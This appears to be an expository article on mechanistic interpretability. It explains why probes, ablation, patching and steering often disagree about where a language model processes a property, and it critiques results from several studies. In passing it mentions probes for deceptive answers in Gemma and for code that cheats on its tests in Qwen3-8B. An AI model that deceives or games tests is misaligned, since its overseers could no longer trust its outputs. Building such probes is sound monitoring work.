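# When correlational localization disagrees with causal intervention in language models

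## What it means to locate something in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the text before it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how these networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. Many of its results are localization claims, meaning claims that a particular component is responsible for a fact, a concept or a behaviour. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can single out. For example, a researcher might claim that a handful of middle layers store the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, or that a single direction in the model's activity is responsible for its refusal of harmful requests.

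Researchers use two kinds of evidence to locate something in a language model. Some record the model's internal activity and look for components whose activity correlates with what they want to locate. Others alter a component and measure how the output changes. The two approaches often point to different components, and so do different ways of altering the same model.

### The parts of a transformer

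Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of working part. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum:

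$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that enters the first layer and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Transformers are convenient to experiment on because a researcher can remove one term from this sum without changing the earlier terms. Later layers, though, compute their terms from the altered total, so those terms change too.

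A model's activations are the numbers in the vectors it computes for each input, while its weights are the parameters fixed by training. Even a small model has many places to look. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and a residual stream 3,072 numbers wide, which makes about 86,000 residual-stream values for each token. A component can be as large as a layer or as small as a single neuron, or it can be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Researchers often get directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction in that set is called an SAE feature.

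### Observing activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. They run the model on labelled text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, record the activations at one layer, and fit the classifier to them. The simplest probes compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A probe's accuracy on fresh examples measures decodability, which is how well one can recover the property from that layer. If a probe on layer 12 classifies 92% of fresh reviews correctly, sentiment is decodable from layer 12. However, the probe is separate from the model, and the model's later layers may not use the information.

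Activation selectivity compares each component's activity on two sets of inputs, without a classifier, and keeps the components whose activity differs most. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, borrowed the idea from brain imaging, where researchers find face-responsive regions by comparing responses to faces and other objects. They gave seven models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For every unit, meaning one coordinate of the residual stream at one layer, they compared the size of its activation at the last token across the two sets, and they kept the top 1%. The result was stable when they ran the search on two separate halves of the data, with the two lists sharing between 63% and 95% of their units, depending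 on the phenomenon.

### Changing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero (zero ablation), its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on some other input (resample ablation). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

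Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran this kind of test after their search. They zeroed the selective units and measured how often each model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for an equal number of random units, so the search had identified units that the models use. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.91 in Gemma-3-4B. When they repeated the test by setting units to average values instead of zero, removing the selective units again lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

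Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every component gives a map, which depends on the pair of prompts. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would show where the model tracks the language, and a pair that contrasts "in the city of" with "in the country of" would show where it selects which attribute to recall. Components that respond the same way to both prompts do not appear on the map.

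Barez and colleagues give one formula that covers both patching and ablation. The effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement value. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching differ only in $\tilde h_S$. When the experimenter replaces the entire state at a site with the one from another run, with nothing learned, the procedure is whole-state patching.

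Patching can be done in two directions. In denoising, the experimenter copies activations from a clean run, where the model answers correctly, into a corrupted run, where it does not, and looks for components that restore the correct answer. In noising, the experimenter copies corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for components where the change makes the model answer incorrectly. Causal tracing, the method behind the best-known claims about where models store facts, is a form of denoising in which the corrupted input is the original prompt with random noise added to its token embeddings.

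Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations during a run, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to get $v$ is to take the average activation over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Researchers usually choose the strength by convention. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses steering to work out what SAE features do, notes that its fixed magnitude is a heuristic for keeping the output readable, and that steering pushes the model into states outside its normal range.

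Weight editing is the only permanent change in this group. The editor alters selected parameters, such as a matrix in one MLP, so that the model answers a question about one fact differently, ideally without changing its other answers.

### Five questions and three levels

Locating a property in a language model can mean at least five things: finding where a probe can decode it, where activity tracks it, where removal impairs the related behaviour, where copying an activation restores that behaviour, or where a change produces a new one. These five approaches may point to different places in the model.

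*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes a standard scheme with three levels of causal question. The first, association, concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid x)$. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if someone acts, as in "Will my headache go if I take an aspirin?" Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that someone set $x$ rather than just observing it. The third, the counterfactual, concerns a particular past case, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Evidence from a higher level can settle questions at a lower one, but not the reverse, no matter how many passive observations are collected.

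Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to language models, with refusal as their example.

- Association licenses the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer.
- Intervention licenses the claim that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested.
- A counterfactual licenses the claim that, on this particular run, a given change would have produced a refusal.

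None of these amounts to the claim "this is the refusal mechanism", but papers often word their findings more loosely. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

The third level, counterfactuals, raises a difficulty peculiar to this field. A doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug that a patient has already taken, but an experimenter can patch a language model by rerunning the identical prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still class ordinary patching as interventional, because a counterfactual also requires a model of how the variables depend on one another. For raw activations, the network's own code arguably supplies that model. Nobody has such a model for a variable like "honesty", and most of the interesting claims are about variables of that sort.

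Pearl's levels separate observation from intervention, but they don't distinguish ablation, patching, steering and weight editing from one another, because all four belong to the second level, intervention. Distinguishing them requires specifying the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a probe, the estimand is the accuracy with which a classifier of a given kind can recover the property. For mean ablation, it is the average change in the score when the experimenter fixes the component at its average value. For patching, it is the average change in the score when the component takes the value it had on a second, specified prompt. One of these quantities can be high for a component while another is zero.

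### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network's input $z$ is +1 or −1, equally often. The network has three components: $a = z$, $b = z$ and $c = 3$. Its output is $y = a \cdot c = 3z$, which it computes without using $b$.

| Question about $z$ | Test | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a probe decode it? | Predict $z$ from the component | Perfect | Perfect | Chance |
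| Where does activity track it? | Compare average activity for $z=+1$ and $z=-1$ | Differs by 2 | Differs by 2 | No difference |
| Where does removal hurt? | Set the component to zero | Output is always 0 | No change | Output is always 0 |
| Where does copying restore it? | Copy from a run with $z=+1$ into a run with $z=-1$ | Output goes from −3 to +3 | No change | No change |
| Where does a change install new behaviour? | Permanently reverse the component's sign | Every answer flips | No change | Every answer flips |

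The variable $z$ can be decoded from component $b$, but $b$ has no effect on the output. A researcher with only a probe could not tell it from $a$. Component $c$ carries no information about $z$, yet there is no output without it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw two distinctions that apply here. The first, between information that a network represents and information that it uses, applies to $b$. The second is between causal relevance and causal role. Zeroing $a$ has exactly the same effect as zeroing $c$, although $a$ carries the answer and $c$ only sets its scale.

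Only the copying test, patching, singles out $a$. Patching is the right method for finding what differs between two runs, but it misses $c$ because $c$ is 3 in both. An engineer could still make the network give the opposite answer every time by editing $c$.

Small choices within one method also affect the result. The average of $c$ is 3, so mean ablation leaves the output unchanged, while zero ablation destroys it. If the researcher compares the size of activations and ignores their sign, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues do, then $a$ and $b$ show no selectivity, because both have size 1 on every input. A probe would still decode $z$ perfectly from either one.

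Real models contain components like $c$. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of enormous activations in LLaMA2-7B. The largest averages about 2,557, compared with a median activation of around 0.2, and it barely varies with the input. These activations sit in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity, and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the four to their average values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Judged by zeroing, these activations would be among the most important components in the model, but judged by replacement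 with their averages, they would seem unimportant. Both results are correct, because the model needs the constant even though it carries no information about the particular text. More recently, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, similarly described the near-constant states that massive activations induce as implicit parameters of the model.

### When interventions disagree

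The direction of patching can produce the same sort of conflict. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both A and B intact, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C needs only one of them intact, denoising finds both A and B, but noising finds neither because C still works when only one is noised. An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would therefore draw a different diagram of the same circuit depending on which test they chose.

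Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither property implies the other. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests, but they reserve "necessary" for claims about what would have happened on a specific input, which an average drop over a set of prompts doesn't establish.

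Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. Hu and colleagues report that briefly silencing one song region in zebra finches immediately disrupts singing, whereas permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution to song.

The result of an intervention, like that of a probe, applies only to the specific question it was designed to test. Disagreements about location come in two kinds. A correlational result may conflict with an intervention, as when a probe decodes a property from a component that could be removed without changing the model's behaviour. Two interventions may also conflict with each other, as in the best-known dispute in the field, over why tracing a fact fails to show where best to edit it.

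## Information that can be decoded but is not used

One way to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode is to delete the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general method in *Amnesic Probing*.

### Deleting a property from BERT

They worked on BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. To delete a property such as part of speech, they first trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations. The weights of such a probe pick out a direction. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, subtracting each activation's component along it leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

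$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

A new probe trained on the altered activations can often still decode the property from other directions. So they removed those directions too, and repeated this until a new probe's accuracy was within a percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting directions also removes any other information encoded along them, so the method needs controls. In one control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. In another, they gave the model the true label of the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop.

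BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
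| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but is not used. A probe found the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet deleting that information very slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much deleting a property hurt word prediction (p = 0.87).

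That correlation is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, because it rests on only six properties and the deletions varied greatly in size. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves little information of any kind, and random removal on that scale did nearly as much harm. Counting only the damage beyond that caused by random removal, the rank correlation across the same six properties is about 0.6.

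The phrase-boundary result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in the main test. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT seems to use both slightly. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage than the one where they deleted them, in which case the probe was detecting information left over from that processing.

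### Syntax probes across 32 models

If probes measured what models rely on, models with more decodable syntax should be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links related words, such as a verb and its subject, and scored each probe by the share of links it got right. They measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

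Agarwal and colleagues found that the scores of three syntax probes explained almost none of the variation in grammatical skill. The best-fitting probe had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049, which is not statistically significant. When they looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, only agreement between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to showed a significant relationship. They doubt that result too, because a control probe trained to recover word meanings rather than syntax could also correlate strongly with a test of word forms.

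They also checked whether the probe recovered the single link that each sentence pair tests, such as the link from subject to verb in an agreement test. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of items.

The study did not intervene on the models, so it can't show that any particular model fails to use the syntactic information it encodes. All 32 models could use the parse trees that the probes found and still differ in grammatical skill for some other reason. The study does weaken the case for using a model's probe score to predict how well it will handle grammar.

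### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual features. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model received a factual claim and an instruction to answer deceptively, then replied "True" or "False". Given a true claim and a false one, the probe at layer 20 scored the true one higher 98% of the time.

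The probe's score is $w^\top h$, where $w$ is its direction and $h$ is the activation. If $d_i$ is the direction of SAE feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, the score splits approximately into contributions from features:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in each feature would move the answer. Of the top 100 features in each ranking, 12 appeared in both. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the features most aligned with the probe were still not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

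They then removed features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equal numbers of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

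The comparison is biased toward the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their estimated effect on the output. The probe-only set is the probe's top features with the most output-sensitive ones removed, so we would expect it to flip fewer answers. When they ranked features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the gap narrowed, with the shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Sensitivity alone doesn't fully explain the gap, since the 16 features with the highest gradients flipped only 5.4%. Ablating a barely active feature changes almost nothing, even if its gradient is large.

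The model does use something along the probe direction, since removing the entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The most effective set of 16 features also came from the probe alone, and removing it flipped 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared set. Tiwari and colleagues selected these features by fitting a small set to reproduce the probe's score, which depends on how active each feature is as well as its direction. It is therefore a mistake to read a list of important features straight off a probe's weights, but probes can still help to find features that matter if researchers check which ones are active and then remove them.

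These features may also have little to do with truth. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Some of this imbalance is expected, because the model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements. But Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared features control a bias in the output rather than whether the answer is correct.

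### Features behind a probe and features behind the next token

A model can also represent something it doesn't need to mention. Suppose a moderation report quotes an abusive message and the next word is "removed". The model may well have registered the abuse, but an explanation of why it wrote "removed" need not include how it did so. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the computation that represents such information from the one that produces the next word.

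Palit and colleagues used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a model's MLPs using sparse features. Transcoders let a researcher trace a number the model computes, usually the score of the next token, back to the features that contributed to it. Palit and colleagues traced back from both the next-token score and the score of a probe, which gave them two sets of features for each prompt. They removed, in turn, the features found only by the probe trace, those found only by the next-token trace, and those found by both.

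These are the results for two probes in Gemma-2-2B, from 50 prompts per concept:

| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trace only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next-token trace only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, this is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs one function but spares another, and a different kind of damage does the reverse. Probes for sentiment and reasoning showed a similar pattern.

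The results for truthfulness are less clear-cut. Removing the probe-only features changed the next token in a quarter of cases and lowered the probe's score by less than a third. Removing the shared features changed two-thirds of the tokens and reduced the score to nearly nothing. Much of what makes truthfulness decodable in this model therefore also affects its output. Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text use causally non-overlapping circuits, but their truthfulness results don't support this. Results from a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, are inconclusive because its truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing. Removing the probe's features, about 11 of them, changed nothing.

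This experiment has some of the last one's circularity, because the probe-only features are defined as those the next-token trace left out. The 0% for toxicity is therefore partly a check that the tracing works. The experiment also lacked a comparison with random sets of the same size, and the next-token sets were usually larger (about 347 features against 190 for toxicity). The behavioural measure is also narrow. Information about toxicity might not affect the next token but still affect whether the model adds a warning two sentences later.

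### A direction that can be read but not steered

Experimenters can also test a decoded property by steering, which adds more of the property instead of removing it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, did this with a distinction from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and ran them through Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the layer-18 activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference between the averages as a direction.

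The direction worked well as a readout. The settled version scored higher than the open one in 91% of 756 new pairs, and 81% of the time on the prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice.

Steering along the same direction barely changed the model's wagers. The model named a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs on 648 prompts at five steering strengths, one of them in the opposite direction. The average wager rose by between 7 and 15 francs at every strength, including the reversed one, and the median change was always zero. Without steering, prompts with a higher score got higher wagers, by 84 francs for each standard deviation, but this difference shrank to 5 francs (p = 0.78) once Walsh and Barkett accounted for topic and amount.

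They think the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt but isn't connected to whatever sets the wager. That may be right, but they tried only one layer and one token position, and a layer that is good for reading a property can be a poor place to steer it. They also argue that the steering can't have been too weak, since reversing it should then have produced at least a small move the other way. This isn't convincing, because steering that is too weak to change the answer in one direction will usually be too weak in the other.

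*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) has a similar problem. It studies Minerva-7B-Instruct, an Italian model that went along with false claims planted in its prompts. A truth probe at layer 10 was 77% accurate, but deleting its direction never restored a correct answer, while deleting the direction associated with the planted false word restored 11 out of 25. Davide and Collovà conclude that the decoded information about truth has no causal role. However, they deleted the false word's direction at layers 19 to 29, so the two interventions differ in depth as well as in direction. It is also unclear why deleting information about truth should make a model more truthful.

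### What a null result can mean

The intervention studies above infer at some point that a model doesn't use a property if changing it has no effect. This inference can be wrong if the intervention left most of the property in place or changed it after the model had already used it. It can also be wrong if later components made up for the loss, which is known as self-repair.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure two of the ways an intervention can fail. It can lack completeness, meaning that it doesn't thoroughly change the property it targets, or selectivity, meaning that it also changes other properties. To measure both, they train separate validation probes, on different data from the probes that guide the intervention, and compare the validation probes' predictions before and after the intervention.

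There are two kinds of intervention to score. A removal tries to erase the property, so a validation probe should afterwards give equal probability to each possible value. A counterfactual intervention tries to replace one value with another, such as singular with plural, so the probe should be certain of the new value. Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's actual output and $P^*$ the ideal one. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Then completeness is

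$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*) \quad \text{(counterfactual)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*) \quad \text{(removal)}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible values. The factor in the second formula stretches the scale so that the worst case is 0. For example, suppose that someone tries to remove grammatical number and the validation probe still gives singular a probability of 90%. The ideal is 50%, so the distance is 0.4 and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

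Selectivity uses a validation probe for some other property, which ideally gives the same output as before:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest possible distance from the starting point. If this probe's probability for "plural" falls from 80% to 60%, the distance is 0.2, $m$ is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective, but that alone does not give it high reliability, because a harmonic mean is low when either score is low.

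They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The target was the number of the subject, and the property to leave alone was the number of the other noun. At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the results included these:

| Method | Kind | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
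|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

By this measure, INLP, the deletion procedure from amnesic probing, left most of the property in place, which makes a null result like the one for phrase boundaries harder to interpret. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. This reversed nearly all of BERT's verb choices, 98.6% of which had been correct before the intervention. In general, more complete and reliable interventions changed BERT's behaviour more, so a researcher who only used a removal method could easily underestimate how much a model uses a property.

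Every method became less selective as Canby and colleagues increased its strength. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains why. A stronger intervention can reach more of the ways a model might encode a property, but it can also do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed the output. Low completeness can therefore make a property that the model uses look unused, while low selectivity can make an unused one look important. The trade-off also appears in the version of the study published a year later (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025), although the ranking of methods changed. The earlier version found linear methods more reliable in the last few layers, whereas the later one found nonlinear methods more reliable almost everywhere.

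Newer methods do better on completeness. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a perfect score for its own method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the much smaller Pythia-70M. But completeness is itself measured with a second probe, the validation probe. A perfect score shows that the new value can be decoded with this probe, but not whether the model's later layers use the same information. The low scores for removal have a related problem, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so removing number produces activations unlike any in the validation probe's training data.

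When Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a second probe, in the model Qwen3-8B, the intervention was incomplete. This probe detected code that cheats on its tests. They first found that only 26% of the probe's signal survived when the SAE rewrote the activations as features. The rest lay in the part that the SAE failed to reproduce. Removing 50 selected features changed 33% of the probe's verdicts on the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2% of its verdicts on the real activations. If they had then measured the model's behaviour and found no effect, they could have concluded very little, because most of the signal was still there. They stopped and reported the case as a limit of the method.

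### Checking that the output is still coherent

An intervention can also fail by breaking the model. If the model produces gibberish, its answers have changed, but the change is not evidence about the property under study. Tiwari and colleagues therefore interpreted a flip only if the model still replied "True" or "False", which it did in every case. A model that answered at random would also pass this check, so they measured the size of the disturbance as well. Removing the shared features took away 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average, and the next-token probabilities stayed close to the original ones (a divergence of 0.11 nats). Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% and flipped fewer answers, so greater damage does not explain why removing the shared features was more effective.

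Walsh and Barkett's model was supposed to reply with exactly two whole numbers, a wager and a risk rating. Under reversed steering, 106 of 216 replies to one group of prompts broke this format. A program that extracts numbers from such replies can pick up the wrong ones, so Walsh and Barkett repeated the analysis on well-formed replies alone and again found a median change of zero.

### An experiment that drew no conclusion

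Even a coherent output doesn't show that the intervention could have produced the effect. Trying the intervention on a case where it should work tests this directly. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran this test in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, and their method failed it.

One study tested whether a probe can tell what a model has decided while it is still writing out its reasoning. The main task was a set of puzzles with several candidate answers, given to Qwen3.5-4B. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified the name that was about to appear 97% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting its next few words. This isn't a general rule, since on multiple-choice questions with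 Qwen3-8B the final answer was easier to decode than the candidate about to be named.

Han and colleagues tested whether the decoded information affects the model's output by steering the layer-20 activations of Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate. As a check, they specified in advance that steering at the point where the model writes its final answer should change that answer. It did so in 0 of 400 cases. Steering elsewhere in the text had some effect, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Because the check failed, they labelled the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information.

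A further experiment suggests that this was wise. Han and colleagues replaced the entire layer-20 state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the state came from a random position and 0.3% with noise of the same size. So the state at layer 20 strongly influences which candidate the model names next, which the steering had not revealed. Han and colleagues add that a complete state taken just before a name must contain what the model needs to write that name, so the swap does not isolate the direction that the probe found. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no intervention, but they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as none.

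They also tested the probe for the final answer, since a probe that finds nothing may be too insensitive. They planted a known signal in the activations and checked whether the probe could recover it. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, accuracy rose from 22% to 32%. The probe can therefore detect that particular signal, though the model might encode its answer in some other form.

Walsh and Barkett also tested their steering on an easier task, asking the model directly whether each outcome was settled or still on paper. Strong steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. Because steering barely changed these answers, its failure to change the model's wagers is weak evidence that the model ignores the distinction when it bets.

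## Layers, features and heads whose activity misleads about their effect

Researchers also use probes and activity scores to choose where to intervene. They steer at the layer where a probe works best, amplify the SAE feature that responds most to a concept, or change the attention heads whose activity fits a hypothesis. Recording activity across a whole model takes far fewer runs than testing each component. But the component with the clearest activity is often a poor one to change, and the model fails without some other components that carry almost no information about the input.

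### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, looked for the best layer for reading emotion and the best layer for steering it in three models that accept text, audio and images. To find the best layer for reading, they trained probes to tell five emotions apart in recordings or images, then tested the probes on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy rose with depth and peaked at layer 27, the last layer (numbering starts at 0).

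To find the best layer to steer, they subtracted the average activation for neutral samples from the average for joyful ones. They then removed the two directions along which all the samples varied most and scaled the result to length 1. With this direction $v$, the intervention was

$$h' = h + 0.12\,\lVert h\rVert\, v$$

so each injection was 12% as long as the activation it changed. The model then continued 30 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each continuation expressed joy. These are the average changes in that probability:

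| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |

Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap in effect between the best-read layer and the layers they steered. That ratio compares an injection at one layer with injections at four, and its denominator is an effect that the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero. They argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 makes the effect seven times larger. But the interval for layer 18 also includes zero. The move adds 0.13 to the effect, and injecting at three more layers adds another 0.40.

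A larger experiment gives better evidence that position matters. Wang and colleagues steered each of the 28 layers separately and generated 100 texts per setting. The effect on joy peaked at layer 18, at +0.19, and was close to zero in the first six layers and the last three.

One reason is that a change at the last layer directly affects the scores for the next token, with no later layer to process it further. Wang and colleagues also converted each layer's activations into next-token scores and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 at layer 23. They infer that the choice of token is already fixed by layer 27.

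The distance between the two peaks makes the probe look like a worse guide than it was. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy had reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering when Wang and colleagues averaged over three emotions. Accuracy then rose slightly and peaked at the end of the network. They had decided in advance to call the result a dissociation if the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers was below 0.30, or if the peaks were at least five layers apart. The correlations were 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models, so only the distance between peaks met its threshold.

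In Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 32 layers, the best layer to read was 25 and the best to steer was 15. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, which has 36, they were 10 and 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best layer to steer always lies between about half and three quarters of the way through the network. They base this rule on only three models, and MiniCPM hardly responded to steering at all. Injecting joy at four of its layers changed the output by only 0.02, with an interval that included zero, so its "best" layer may just reflect noise.

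They also propose a formula for the effect of steering at layer $\ell$ in a model whose last layer is $L$:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max\big(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell)-\theta\big)\times\max\big(0,\ L-\ell-\tau\big)$$

According to this formula, steering works where the emotion is already decodable and enough layers remain to act on it. With $\theta$ and $\tau$ fitted separately to each model, the predicted layer was correct in Qwen, off by one in Phi-4 and off by nine in MiniCPM.

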